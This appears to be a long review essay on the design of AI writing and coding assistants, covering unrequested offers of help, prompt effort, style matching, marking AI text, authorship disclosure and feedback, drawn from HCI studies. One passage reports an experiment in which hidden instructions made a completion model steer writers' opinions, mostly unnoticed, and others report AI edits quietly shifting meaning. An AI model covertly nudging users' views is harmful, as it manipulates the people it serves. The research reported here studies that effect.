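Writers have had mixed reactions to unrequested help. In *AToM CoWriter*, Yoshida, Tateno and colleagues (2026) built a tool that prepared suggestions whenever a story writer stopped typing for 20 seconds, and tested it with 21 engineers. They had expected unrequested suggestions to reduce writers' sense of ownership but saw no sign of this. They think one reason is that people feel free to discard a suggestion when they haven't worked on a prompt for it. This is plausible, although a sample this small could easily miss a moderate loss of ownership. Pauses were a poor guide to who needed help, because some writers paused to think and others struggled while typing. One participant liked suggestions about phrasing but felt as if "my territory was invaded" when the tool offered unrequested ideas for the story's theme.

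### Imagined offers and real ones

Unrequested help makes people feel worse in the vignettes, yet people take up about half of it in the studies of real use. Both results can be true because the studies measured different things. A developer can use a suggestion and still feel a little stupid, but neither Pu and colleagues nor Kuo and colleagues asked about self-threat.

Vignettes are good at isolating one cause because researchers randomly assign hundreds of people to read scenes that differ in only a few sentences. But the reader imagines a single message from a helper they have no history with, and never finds out whether the help was any good. If Leila extends the formula and the total is right, she may feel more grateful than threatened. A real offer can also be worse than an imagined one, for instance when it is the tenth that day and interrupts a calculation. Harari and Amir acknowledge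 that they measured what people intended to do, and that links to actual use remain untested.

Small studies of real use avoid these problems but have their own. The 398 interventions in Codellaborator came from only 18 students, so a few who engaged with nearly everything could have raised the average. The students were also doing half-hour exercises they had no reason to care about, so they had less sense of authorship to protect than people working on their own projects. The professionals in the JetBrains study worked on real projects, but they came from the company's own research panel and already used AI regularly. Such studies are better for identifying when offers go badly than for estimating how often they would succeed among ordinary users.

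A more convincing test, which none of these studies ran, would follow people using a real assistant for several weeks, randomly vary when it offers help, and occasionally survey them on how capable they feel and how much the work feels like their own.

### Working out whether an offer pays

In 1999 Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, argued that an assistant should weigh the value of acting against the cost of interrupting. The figures from Codellaborator show how a designer could do this. Let E be the value of one intervention that the user engages with, D the cost of one disruption and I the cost of one ignored intervention. The 398 interventions were worth making if

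212 × E > 48 × D + 138 × I.

If ignored interventions take up none of the programmer's time, the last term disappears, and E must be more than 48 ÷ 212 of D, or about 0.23 of D. For example, if a disruption takes two minutes, each engagement has to save more than about 27 seconds. That seems easy to achieve, and it would justify an assistant that offers help fairly often.

But an offer can burden users even when they ignore it. Some participants in Yoshida and colleagues' study felt more time pressure just from seeing a red dot that meant a suggestion was ready. The result changes quickly once ignored offers impose a burden.

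| Cost of an ignored offer, as a share of a disruption | What one engagement must be worth, as a share of a disruption |
|---|---|
| 0 | more than 0.23 |
| 0.1 | more than 0.29 |
| 0.25 | more than 0.39 |
| 0.5 | more than 0.55 |
| 1 | more than 0.88 |

Even a small self-threat would add up, because it would come with every offer, including those that people accept. If each of the 398 interventions did a tenth as much harm this way as a disruption does, the benefit of an engagement would have to be more than 0.41 times the harm of a disruption for the interventions to do more good than harm overall, even if ignored ones did no other harm.

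The same calculation shows why timing matters so much. After declined edits in the JetBrains study, developers opened about 12 notices and closed about 24, so the benefit of opening a notice would have to be more than twice the burden of closing one for the notices to be worthwhile. After commits, the ratio of closures to openings was at most 0.92, even if every developer who didn't open the notice closed it. Closing a notice is usually less of a burden than a disruption in Codellaborator was, so the figures from the two studies aren't directly comparable.

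E is easy to overestimate. The right comparison is with what would have happened if the assistant had waited. If Leila would have found the missing rows a minute later, the offer saved her a minute and took away the chance to find them herself. If she would never have found them, it saved her from sending out a wrong total. People also weigh these gains and losses differently. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) introduces a test of timing in group chats that allows several acceptable moments for an AI to speak, because the people in the chats persistently disagreed about the best one. Designers can measure how often users engage, but they have to ask users what they lose when interrupted.

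### Choosing the moment

For ordinary help, the assistant should wait for a boundary. In programming, good boundaries include a test run, a large paste and a commit. Leila reaches one when she saves the spreadsheet or moves on to April. Boundaries are harder to detect in prose, and none of these studies compared them there, but the end of a section is probably a safer time to offer help than a pause mid-sentence. A pause alone is a bad trigger unless the user has chosen it, as people did with the timer. Offering help right after the user has refused it is even worse.

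An assistant should interrupt unasked when staying silent would do far more harm than the interruption. If Leila is about to send the wrong total to the tax office, the assistant should tell her at once, but it can wait until she asks before mentioning a misplaced comma in an internal note.

Offering help is usually better than acting unasked, even though asking permission did not reduce self-threat in Harari and Amir's experiment. An offer leaves the user's work unchanged. Unexpected edits were a main source of disruption in Codellaborator, and the writers whom Reza and colleagues interviewed disliked the idea of tools that insert text directly. The assistant could make small changes unasked if the user has already agreed to them, such as spelling corrections, and can see and undo each one.

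The offer should describe the work, not the person. "The total leaves out the last three sales" gives Leila a fact she can use, whereas "You seem to be having trouble with this formula" is a judgment of her ability. Harari and Amir also suggest praising the user's work before offering help, or presenting the help as something to build on. They didn't test either idea, and praise attached to every offer would soon sound automatic. Where the user's pride is involved, as with the theme of a story, the assistant should probably say nothing unless asked.

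### Backing off and switching off

Codellaborator first intervened after 30 seconds of idleness and added 30 seconds to the wait each time the student ignored it. A designer could apply this rule separately to each kind of offer. If Leila ignores two suggestions about layout, the assistant should make fewer of those but could still mention missing rows. Closing an offer should count for more than ignoring it, because she may not have noticed the one she ignored. But the assistant shouldn't stop making offers permanently because she closed one. Developers who tried an early version of the JetBrains tool said they often rejected suggestions because they were switching tasks rather than because they disapproved.

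The assistant should also drop a pending offer when the user starts to type a question. Codellaborator did this so that a student with a question didn't have to deal with the AI's offer first.

Users also need a way to turn offers off, preferably from the offer itself, so they don't have to search a settings menu. One student in Pu and colleagues' study switched GitHub Copilot, a commercial coding assistant, off to concentrate and on again for inspiration. The choice should last until the user changes it. It should also remove badges and red dots, because even a silent notice can distract. Leila might want to keep one exception, such as a warning before she sends figures to the tax office, and the assistant could suggest it once, when she turns everything else off.

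## Choosing how long suggestions are and how much the user puts in

Even when an assistant's suggestions are well timed, their length and the effort they require from the user also matter. When a writer pauses mid-sentence, the assistant could supply three words or the rest of the page. A designer has four things to decide.

- Length: a few words, a sentence or a whole paragraph.
- Number of alternatives: one suggestion to take or leave, or several to choose from.
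- Effort to accept: none if the text goes in automatically, one key for all of it, one key for each word, or retyping.
- Effort to obtain: nothing beyond a pause in typing, a three-word request, or a detailed description of what the user wants.

The effect of a suggestion's length depends on how the writer accepts it. When an 80-word paragraph appears at a pause, a writer who can insert it with one press of Tab makes a single decision about all of it. Requiring a key press for each word gives the writer 80 chances to stop, although they can still press the key repeatedly without reading.

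### Longer prompts

The effort of obtaining text is the best studied of the four. For *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, Joshi and Vogel (2024) had 31 people each produce four stories of 150 to 200 words, each based on three given nouns. Participants wrote one story themselves. For each of the other three, they wrote a prompt of a fixed length, which GPT-3.5 turned into a story.

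| What the person wrote | Ownership (1–7) | Mental demand (1–7) | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt of 3 words | 1.80 | 1.61 | 5.3 |
| A prompt of 50–100 words | 3.90 | 2.68 | 3.9 |
| A prompt of 150–200 words | 4.57 | 3.90 | 8.4 |
| The whole story, without AI | 6.29 | 4.10 | 9.5 |

The 5.3 minutes for three words is probably due to a few people leaving the page open, since the times varied enormously. Most of the gain in ownership came from writing 50 to 100 words instead of three. Increasing that to 150 words added only 0.67 points and roughly doubled the time. At that length, people saved about a minute compared with writing the story themselves, but still felt much less ownership of it.

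In a second experiment, with 34 new people, even longer prompts did not close the gap. People could write a prompt longer than the finished story and still feel that the story was only partly theirs. Ownership averaged 4.69 with a 150-word minimum, 4.70 with 175 and 4.54 with 200, compared with 6.19 for stories written without AI.

This is probably because the model rewrote what they gave it. In the first experiment, longer prompts produced stories closer in meaning to the prompt, but in the second, both this similarity and ownership stopped rising. Joshi and Vogel ran the same prompts through two newer models, and the stories were no closer to the prompts. This fits Gero and colleagues' finding that people feel much less ownership of an AI draft, even when it follows their own outline. A detailed prompt seems to recover part of the lost ownership, and the rest may depend on whether users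 write the sentences themselves.

### Making short prompts a nuisance

Few people would use a product that refused any prompt under 150 words, so Joshi and Vogel tried a softer method, a send button that people had to hold down longer for short prompts. In an experiment with 156 people, prompts averaged 35 words with an ordinary button, 77 with a delay of up to 20 seconds and 75 with a delay of up to a minute. A progress bar without a delay made no difference. But most people wrote either fewer than 50 words or more than 150, and some said that holding the button was easier than writing.

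The later experiment by Joshi and Vogel measured ownership, which that one didn't. It compared three ways of sending a prompt: an ordinary button, the one-minute delay, and a slider that people moved up and down to fill a gauge. People had to move the slider 203 times to send a 15-word prompt but could send a 150-word prompt at once. A follow-up with different people added short questions from an AI whenever the writer paused, such as how the relationship between the characters influenced the story. The table gives medians for 29 people without the questions and 30 with them.

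| How people sent the prompt | Words, no questions | Ownership (0–100), no questions | Words, with questions | Ownership (0–100), with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary button | 15 | 28.3 | 19 | 39.5 |
| Holding the button | 35 | 41.0 | 155 | 59.1 |
| Moving the slider | 49 | 47.5 | 150.5 | 49.4 |

Both techniques led people to write longer prompts and feel more ownership. They also made people more frustrated, though median frustration was at most 13.5 out of 100 wherever Joshi and Vogel reported it. One person called the slider "a bit annoying" but felt that the result was more of a personal effort. Of the 30 people who got questions, 24 welcomed them and four found them distracting or annoying.

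The questions added over 100 words to the typical prompt when people also faced a delay or a slider. Ownership was higher with questions in all three rows, but none of the differences between the two experiments was significant, so Joshi and Vogel conclude that the longer prompts did not improve ownership further. With groups of about 30, though, a moderate gain could easily fail to reach significance.

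The evidence for the delay and the slider is also limited. Everyone used the ordinary button first, so by the time they tried the other two they had practised on one story and may have come to like the task more. They were also paid to stay, whereas someone writing a birthday message would probably open a different assistant rather than move a slider 200 times. Joshi and Vogel suggest letting users choose when to turn on the friction, as some people lock their phones to get work done.

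### Choosing text and correcting it

The effort of accepting text matters in a different way. In *Suggestion Lists vs. Continuous Generation* (Lehmann, Markert and colleagues, 2022), 18 people wrote birthday emails and holiday stories on their phones. Each person typed some texts unaided. For the rest, they chose from a list of three AI phrases or watched the AI add a word every second until they stopped it to make corrections.

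| Measure | Typing alone | Choosing from a list | Automatic insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt like the author (median, 1–5) | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Satisfied with the text (median, 1–5) | 4.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Key presses per text | 325 | 171 | 341 |
| Of which deletions | 46 | 40 | 188 |
| Seconds per text | 146 | 189 | 212 |

People pressed twice as many keys with automatic insertion as with the list, yet felt less like authors. More than half of those presses were deletions, and deleting unwanted text takes effort without adding anything of the writer's own. Some of the deletions were needed because the model, GPT-2, often wrote things people didn't mean. A current model would need less correcting. People might then feel more like authors because the text suits them, or less because they had hardly touched it.

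For the birthday email, 14 of the 18 participants preferred the list to automatic insertion, mostly because it gave them more control. Just as many preferred plain typing to either, often because typing made it easier to include something personal.

Nine people thought three suggestions were too few, and nine thought three were right. Lehmann and colleagues had chosen three because an earlier study of email writing found that showing more suggestions gave people more ideas but slowed them down. Offering several alternatives for one gap at least leaves the writer a choice, but the researchers who built CoAuthor, an earlier co-writing tool, suspected that people who receive more suggestions throughout a text write less and feel less ownership.

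Twelve people were happy with phrases of eight to twelve words, and five found them too long. Joshi and Vogel also cite a 2024 experiment by Paramveer Dhillon and colleagues in which suggested paragraphs reduced ownership more than suggested sentences did. But people still felt less ownership with the editor that Zhang and colleagues tested, even though it offered only one sentence at a time.

### Effort or control

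One explanation for the prompt results is that people value what they have worked for. Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely named this the IKEA effect in 2012. In their experiments, people who had assembled a plain storage box offered more money for it than people given the same box ready-made, and amateurs valued their own origami far more than other people did. The effect disappeared when people had to leave the box unfinished.

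The people who built the box followed printed instructions and had no say in the design, so labour alone seems to have raised its value to them. But Norton and colleagues asked what people would pay for the box, not whether they felt like its maker. The builders had also really made the box, whereas someone who holds down a button for a minute hasn't written a story.

Even a slider that has no effect on the output would be useful if effort itself creates a sense of ownership. But if ownership comes from the control and detail that usually accompany effort, designers should make it as easy as possible for users to provide those details.

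Joshi and Vogel lean towards effort as the explanation for ownership. In both of their later experiments, ownership correlated more strongly with mental demand (0.50 and 0.62) than with prompt length (0.28 and 0.37), and one participant felt closer to the story because "I sort of had to work for it". But mental demand in this task mostly means thinking up a plot, which also gives people control over the story. Physical demand is a better measure of labour alone, and it correlated with ownership more weakly (0.35) and in only one of the experiments. The deletions in Lehmann and colleagues' study also suggest that labour alone adds little, as do the AI-written goals that Chi and colleagues' participants retyped word for word and still felt little ownership of. The effort that matters most is therefore probably thinking that changes the text.

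An experiment could separate the effects of labour and control by varying them independently. Half the participants would write a 50-word plot of their own, and the other half would retype a stranger's plot. Within each half, some would send the plot with one click, and the rest would have to hold the button for a minute, which they could not shorten by writing more. If labour matters in itself, the people who held the button should feel more ownership, even of the stranger's plot. If control matters, the people who invented a plot should feel more ownership than those who copied one.

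Inventing a plot gives people more control than copying one, but it also takes more thought, so isolating the effect of control would require another comparison. Some people could choose a setting, a hero and an ending from menus, while others were given the same selections. Choosing from a menu takes almost no work, so any extra sense of ownership among the choosers would have to come from making the choice.

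### Completions that lean one way

A completion also shows writers an idea before they have finished forming their own. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others saw grey text at the cursor whenever they paused, and could accept it one word at a time. For one group, hidden instructions made the model, GPT-3, argue that social media is good for society, and for another group that it is bad.

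People who had the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Opinions also shifted in a survey afterwards, where 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written unaided (d = 0.22).

Laziness explains some of the change in the posts, since people who finished fastest followed the assistant most. But posts that took four to six minutes also changed, and writers on average wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any AI text. A low acceptance rate therefore doesn't show that an assistant has little influence.

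Few people noticed the assistant's bias. Only 10% of those who shared its view thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. More than half of those who disagreed still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable, and only about a fifth thought the assistant had affected their argument.

Jakesch and colleagues slanted the model strongly to find out what was possible, and ran the survey within minutes of the writing, so the experiment can't show how much an ordinary assistant sways people or for how long. Later studies suggest that AI can change what people say without anyone intending it, but they looked at kinds of help other than inline completions.

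In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found that extensive use of a language model led to nearly 70% more essays that took no side on the question they were meant to answer. Heavy users were also more likely to say the writing was less creative and not in their voice. When the researchers had models revise essays from 2021, the meaning shifted even when they asked only for grammar corrections. They illustrate this with software that maps texts by meaning, and a reader might not notice every shift it shows. Still, the finding is a good reason to let writers check even small corrections. In *AI tools can quietly shift your opinions*, Mehrotra (2026) reports a similar result for social media posts, which AI tools nudged towards one side of a debate despite instructions to preserve the meaning.

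AI text can influence people who only read it. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), people who saw an AI summary above or among their search results moved towards its position on publicly debated issues. In *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave 3,132 people difficult questions, chosen because the AI got them wrong, and let them leave any unanswered. With AI advice available, hardly anyone declined to answer, whether they had asked for the advice or it appeared automatically. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, and nearly twice as confident. Similarly, a writer who would have left a gap or admitted to being unsure may instead use a fluent completion because it is already there.

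Users can also keep using a chatbot's words after the conversation ends. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model’s Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 496 people had a short conversation with a chatbot. They picked up its words and were still using them after an unrelated task.

Warnings may not be enough to prevent such effects. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels changed how people saw a chatbot that took their side, but not how much it influenced them. Waiting until the writer has stated a position may help more, at least if the assistant has no hidden instructions to steer the writer. During Jakesch and colleagues' preparations, GPT-3 tended to continue in the writer's direction when the writer argued firmly for one view, and the researchers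 had to add a second hidden instruction to pull it back.

### One paragraph, three completions

Amina, the nurse defending the night bus, has written, "The council says the night bus carries too few people to justify its cost." She types "But" and stops to think.

A short completion offers "the people who use it". This nudges her towards writing about the passengers, when she might otherwise have disputed the council's figures. But the sentence has no main verb yet, so she still decides what to say about those people. She presses Tab and adds "are the ones who'll be looking after you at 3 a.m."

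A longer suggestion reads "for shift workers, it is often the only safe way home." This supplies a claim based on safety, and Amina decides whether that is her main point and what should support it. She accepts the sentence, deletes "often" because there is no other way on her route, and then describes her walk home in January. If she had been about to write that the council counted passengers in the wrong month, she may never return to that point.

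The longest completion begins with the same sentence and continues: "Nurses, cleaners and security guards keep our city running while others sleep. Cutting the service would force more people into cars, adding to congestion and pollution. The council should reconsider this short-sighted decision." The assistant has chosen the arguments, their order and the tone, and has left out January. Amina can still cut or rewrite any of it, but her work has changed from deciding what to say to looking for reasons to object. The paragraph reads well, so she might press Tab and move on. At the meeting, she would then have to defend calling the councillors' decision "short-sighted" and arguing that the cut would add to congestion, even though there is little traffic at four in the morning.

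## Matching the user's style and showing what the AI wrote

Amina might reject the longest completion before she considers its arguments, because she would never call a decision "short-sighted". *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (Wei, Subbiah and colleagues, 2026) asked people to describe one recent task with AI that felt like their own and one that didn't. When a writing task didn't feel like their own, a common reason was the voice of the text. "It sounded nothing like me," one person said of an email. The 64 people who described a task came mostly from the researchers' own networks and used AI heavily, so the survey can't show how common this complaint is in general.

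An assistant adapted to Amina's writing style could avoid phrases she would never use. But she would then find it easier to accept its suggestions without much thought, and might later struggle to tell them from her own sentences.

### A coach and a writing sample

In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, people felt less ownership of a proposal and a cover letter written with one-sentence AI suggestions than of an email written without AI. The experiment also tested two ways of making the suggestions feel less foreign. For the cover letter, the suggestions came from a persona called Emma, presented as a style and tone coach. Separately, half of the participants submitted a sample of their earlier writing. GPT-4o summarised the sample in five points on features such as tone and sentence structure, and the editor added these points to the prompt for each suggestion.

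The coach didn't prevent the loss of users' sense of ownership, which was only slightly smaller for the coached cover letter than for the proposal. Style matching raised ownership by 0.43 points on average, but that average includes the email task, which had no suggestions to match to the user's style. An appendix gives separate results for each task.

| Task | Ownership compared with the unaided email, no style matching | Ownership compared with the unaided email, with style matching |
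|---|---|---|
| Proposal, plain suggestions | −1.15 | −0.91 |
| Cover letter, suggestions from the coach | −1.23 | −0.47 (not significant) |

Without style matching, ownership fell about as much with the coach as with plain suggestions. Matching raised ownership of the cover letter by 0.86 points. It raised ownership of the proposal by only 0.34, which could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a coach and a matched style work well together. But the study used the coach only for cover letters, and people may care more about their own voice in a letter about themselves than in a proposal for a software feature.

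People whose suggestions matched their style also used more of them. AI text made up roughly 30% of the assisted documents, and matching added about five percentage points. These writers felt more ownership even though the AI had written slightly more of the text.

Some of the gain may have come from expecting a good match, since only people in the matched group had handed in a sample. Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) dealt with this in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* by collecting samples from all 30 participants and telling everyone that the AI had learned their style. Only half got a model trained on their own texts. The postcards this model wrote were somewhat closer to the person's style, but people felt no more ownership of them. With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The AI also wrote the entire postcard, and a familiar tone may matter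 less when the user has written nothing.

Style matching can also copy the wrong style. One person whose sample was a short story about gardening got a job application that likened a software tool to "breaths of fresh air revitalizing weary landscapes". Without a sample, the editor tended to produce stock phrases such as "leverage my technical expertise and innovative mindset". Amina's assistant should learn from her letters to newspapers, if she has any, not her shift reports. It should also ask before reading the letters and let her delete the samples and the summary.

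### Suggestions built from the user's reading

Personalisation had the opposite effect on ownership in the experiment reported in *AI Personalization Paradox* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The 46 participants read two opposing articles on a topic such as vaping, highlighted whatever they liked, and wrote an essay of 350 to 500 words with AI suggestions on request. The AI drew on the full articles for 22 participants and only on the passages they had highlighted for the other 24. Everyone knew which version they had.

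| Measure | AI used the full articles | AI used the person's highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership (1–7) | 4.80 | 3.72 |
| Autonomy (1–7) | 5.38 | 4.39 |
| Credit given to oneself (1–7) | 5.42 | 4.64 |
| Share of the articles highlighted | 5% | 45% |
| Share of AI passages accepted | 31% | 49% |
| Unchanged AI text in the final essay | 71% | 92% |
| Edits | 1,847 | 588 |

People whose highlights guided the AI spent about three minutes longer reading, but they seem to have used the time to collect material for it, which Qin and colleagues call "feeding the AI". Within this group, those who highlighted more felt less ownership of their essays (a correlation of −0.45). "Feeding the AI" is a plausible explanation, but the researchers inferred it from behaviour rather than asking people why they highlighted. It also fits the evidence on long prompts and slow buttons, where effort seemed to add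 little to ownership unless it involved thinking that changed the text.

### Wording, content or amount

These two experiments may not conflict if matching a writer's wording differs from supplying personalised content. The sample in Zhang and colleagues' experiment changed how a suggestion sounded, while the highlights in Qin and colleagues' experiment changed what it said and left the wording to GPT-4.1. An assistant that phrases Amina's point the way she would helps her make it, whereas one that builds an argument from passages she marked makes the argument for her. Similarly, one user of PeerPen, the tool for replying to strangers' posts in mental health communities, felt most secure about ownership when they wrote a reply first and had the AI strengthen it, even though they called the collaboration "about a 50-50 effort".

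But the distinction explains only part of the difference. Qin and colleagues' comparison group also got AI content from the same articles, so AI content alone can't explain why the people who highlighted felt less ownership. If anything, they had more say over that content. Zhang and colleagues' suggestions also did more than rephrase, because Emma was instructed to cover any skills or reasons for applying that the letter hadn't yet mentioned.

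The amount of AI text probably matters more. AI text made up about a third of the documents with matched suggestions in one experiment and 92% of the essays built from highlights in the other. In both, people accepted more when the suggestions were personalised. If each suggestion is a single sentence and writers still do most of the writing, accepting a few more may reduce their sense of ownership only slightly, and a better fit can make up for it. But if the assistant offers whole paragraphs, a better fit may lead people to stop writing. Nobody has tested this by varying wording and content separately while holding the amount of AI text constant. Until someone does, it seems safer to match the user's style in short suggestions than to use style matching to make long drafts more convincing.

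### Editing a draft until it sounds right

Users can also edit AI text to match their own style. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) had 81 people write texts in which they considered personal style important, such as wedding vows or an apology. They wrote some texts unaided. For the others, they listed the details they wanted to include, received an AI draft of about 150 words, and edited it to sound like themselves. The researchers compared the texts using software trained to recognise authors by their style.

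Editing moved the drafts towards each person's own style (by 0.55 standard deviations) and away from the AI's (by 0.41). One person cut "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" to "an amazing man". Others switched to British spelling or replaced "cozy" with "comfortable", and a few added clichés of their own. But the edited texts were still much closer to AI writing than to the person's unaided writing. They were also more like other people's edited drafts than like the same person's unaided texts.

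The participants didn't notice this gap, or didn't mind it. They rated the edited texts just as representative of their style as the ones they had written alone. Afterwards, 58 of the 81 said they would prefer to edit an AI draft for this kind of writing, and 20 said they would rather write unaided.

People thought their edited texts sounded like them, but the software measured only a partial match with their style. The software may be detecting habits that no reader would notice. It also had to compare different kinds of text, such as someone's edited vows with an apology they wrote unaided. The most important judge of wedding vows is the person hearing them, but the experiment had no recipients. The details were invented, and nobody sent the texts or read them out.

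The experiment also didn't measure whether participants felt the texts were their own work. *TombWriter* (2026) describes five people who wrote stories with an AI tool. All five claimed ownership, and several distinguished ownership from whether a story was in their voice. But one was reluctant to own a story that was so obviously AI-written and would "expect to be called out" for pasting it. Someone who edits an AI draft until it sounds right may remove the signs of AI help without doing much more of the writing.

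A draft in the wrong voice can also be useful. Some of the people Wei and colleagues surveyed said seeing what they didn't want helped them work out what they wanted. One felt more ownership "because AI failed so horribly". An assistant that imitated the user perfectly would give them less to disagree with.

### Whose name goes on the text

The same study by Draxler and colleagues showed that people may put their names to texts that don't feel like theirs. The 30 participants made four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York and uploaded them to a website with a blank field for the author. They wrote one themselves, changed up to 30 words of an AI text for another, picked one of three AI texts for the third, and simply received the fourth.

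For all three kinds of AI postcard, participants tended to say the text should belong to the AI. Yet only six or seven of the 30 named the AI in the author field, depending on the kind of postcard. Draxler and colleagues called this the AI ghostwriter effect, after the ghostwriters who write speeches and memoirs without credit. Some participants saw the AI as just a tool. Others worried that friends would be offended if they knew the sender "couldn't be bothered" to write.

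In a second experiment, 96 people received ready-made postcards and chose the author from a menu that included their own name, "AI", "GPT-3", "Human" and "Sasha", a fictional human ghostwriter. Seventy-one people (74%) credited the AI, compared with seven of 30 (23%) for the ready-made postcard in the first experiment. Offering the AI as an option probably explains much of the increase, but the experiments also involved different people and took place five months apart, with ChatGPT released in between.

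When the same texts supposedly came from Sasha, a human writer, 79 of the 96 people credited Sasha. Draxler and colleagues call the gap between human and AI credit large, but the difference is eight people. Their test statistic, 31.92, is also too big, since the test they name could give at most 8 with these counts. The evidence that people credit an AI less readily than a human is therefore weaker than the paper suggests.

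Later work confirms that felt and declared authorship can differ in both directions. Wei and colleagues found people who were proud of their work but reluctant to mention AI. "Not that I'm not proud, but there is a stigma," one said. Others disowned a text and would readily have said an AI wrote it, because they didn't want credit they hadn't earned. Willingness to disclose depended heavily on the audience, and some would tell colleagues but not clients.

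Writers and readers may also disagree about when AI use should be disclosed. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, gave people short descriptions of writing situations and asked whether the writer should disclose the use of AI. Low effort by the writer made no significant difference. When the writer's use of AI was less intentional, people in the role of reader saw more need for disclosure, while those in the role of writer saw less. Inline completions could easily cause this disagreement, since a writer who never asked for help may not think of accepting a suggestion as using AI.

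### What writers forget

Even a writer who wants to disclose their use of AI may not remember what came from it. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people think of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, then write a sentence about each idea. They used a chatbot for the idea, the sentence, both or neither. About a week later, they had to say where each idea and sentence had come from.

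People best remembered what had come from them and what had come from the AI when they had done everything themselves, and they had the most trouble with mixed work. When the AI had supplied the idea and the person had written the sentence, the odds of correctly naming the source of the idea were 95% lower. For illustration, someone who is right 95% of the time has odds of 19 to 1, and lowering those odds by 95% would leave them right about half the time. When the person had supplied the idea and the AI had written the sentence, the odds were 86% lower. People also overestimated how well they remembered.

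The evidence on ownership favours mixed work, in which the user and the assistant both contribute to the same text. Amina may know on Monday which sentence about shift workers the assistant wrote, but by the council meeting a week later she could easily misremember. She might also credit the AI with a point that was hers.

### Marking AI text

An interface can show which text the AI wrote both while the writer is deciding whether to accept it and later, in the finished document. During the decision, it can display the suggestion in a different colour and add it only when the writer presses a key. In Zhang and colleagues' editor, suggestions appeared in grey and turned black once the writer accepted them. Every suggestion appeared this way, so the experiment can't show whether the grey made any difference. The finished document had no marks to remind the writer which text came from the AI.

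To keep the marks afterwards, the editor has to record which words came from a suggestion and track them as the text changes. *The HaLLMark Effect* (Hoque, Shelton and colleagues, 2023) presents an editor that does this. It colours AI text orange, and writers can colour passages green if the AI only influenced them. A side panel shows the AI's share of the text and a timeline of prompts, each linked to the passage it led to.

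Thirteen creative writers each wrote one story in this editor, HaLLMark, and one in a plain editor with a chat window, with 20 minutes for each. AI text made up an average of 3.5% of the story in HaLLMark and 13.7% in the plain editor, although the writers sent about as many prompts in both. Rewording may explain some of the difference, because HaLLMark stopped counting AI text once the writer had rewritten it. One writer said the colours and the percentage "encouraged me to modify text generated by the machine".

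The average ownership rating rose from 3.39 (95% CI 2.00 to 4.76) to 4.92 (95% CI 4.15 to 5.69) out of 7, but these estimates are imprecise. People rated how comfortable they would be publishing the story under their own name, which is closer to declared authorship than to feeling that they made it. Ratings of pride didn't clearly differ. Everyone had read official guidance on AI-assisted writing beforehand, so they may have been unusually alert to how much AI text they used. If marking does raise ownership, it may do so mainly by prompting people to use less AI text.

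The evidence on disclosure is less direct. Writers thought HaLLMark would be much more helpful than the plain editor for telling others how they had used AI (6.31 against 3.14), but the study didn't ask them to tell anyone. Two had reservations about sharing the record. One expected readers to "nitpick", and the other was willing to share the timeline but not the percentage, which could reduce a story to a single number. Draxler and colleagues' menu is better evidence that design can change what people declare, although it changed the form at the end rather than the marks in the text.

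### A record for Amina's article

Amina accepted one suggested sentence, "for shift workers, it is often the only safe way home", and deleted "often". Her text editor could mark the sentence in a pale colour that she can switch off while writing, as two of the HaLLMark writers wanted. It should also keep the original suggestion and her change, so she can check the source before the meeting.

A percentage would be less useful. The sentence is a tiny part of a 900-word article, but it may contain the main argument, and the percentage depends on whether the sentence counts as hers once she deletes a word. Hoque and colleagues found the same problem in the rules of the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation that limited AI text to 5% without explaining how to measure it.

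When Amina is ready to submit the article, the editor could offer a short note based on the record: "I wrote this article. An AI assistant found the passenger figures and suggested one sentence, which I edited." In Wei and colleagues' survey, people who were cautious about disclosure generally preferred to describe how they had used AI rather than use a simple label, which they feared would erase their own work. A separate field for help received would let the form mention the AI without listing it as an author, which publishers' policies generally don't allow. Amina should be able to correct the note and decide who sees it, subject to the newspaper's rules. The full record should stay private unless she chooses to share it, because it also contains her abandoned ideas and every suggestion she turned down.

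## Giving feedback on the user's work

If an assistant only comments on Amina's draft, she makes every change herself, so there is no AI text to mark or disclose. This should protect her sense of authorship better than a rewrite would. But a comment can still push her into a change she doesn't want, and it can increase or reduce her motivation to keep writing.

Self-determination theory distinguishes informational feedback, which gives people information about how they are doing, from controlling feedback, which pressures them to comply. Suppose Amina quotes passenger numbers without giving the year. "It isn't clear which year these figures come from" is informational because it describes the problem and leaves the remedy to her. "You should have given the year" is controlling. Praise can be either kind. "Your example answers the council's objection" lets her know what worked, whereas "Good,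 you changed it as I asked" rewards her for complying.

### Pressure and praise

Richard Ryan compared the two kinds of feedback in an experiment with 128 undergraduates, reported in *Control and information in the intrapersonal sphere* (1982). The students looked for hidden figures in three puzzles. Half got informational feedback and half got controlling feedback, either from the experimenter or from themselves. Ryan then observed them in a free-choice period like Deci's. Controlling feedback reduced intrinsic motivation no matter who gave it.

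Ryan's result for the students who gave themselves the feedback is the most relevant to software, because an assistant has no power over Amina. It suggests that controlling words can do harm even when nobody is there to enforce them.

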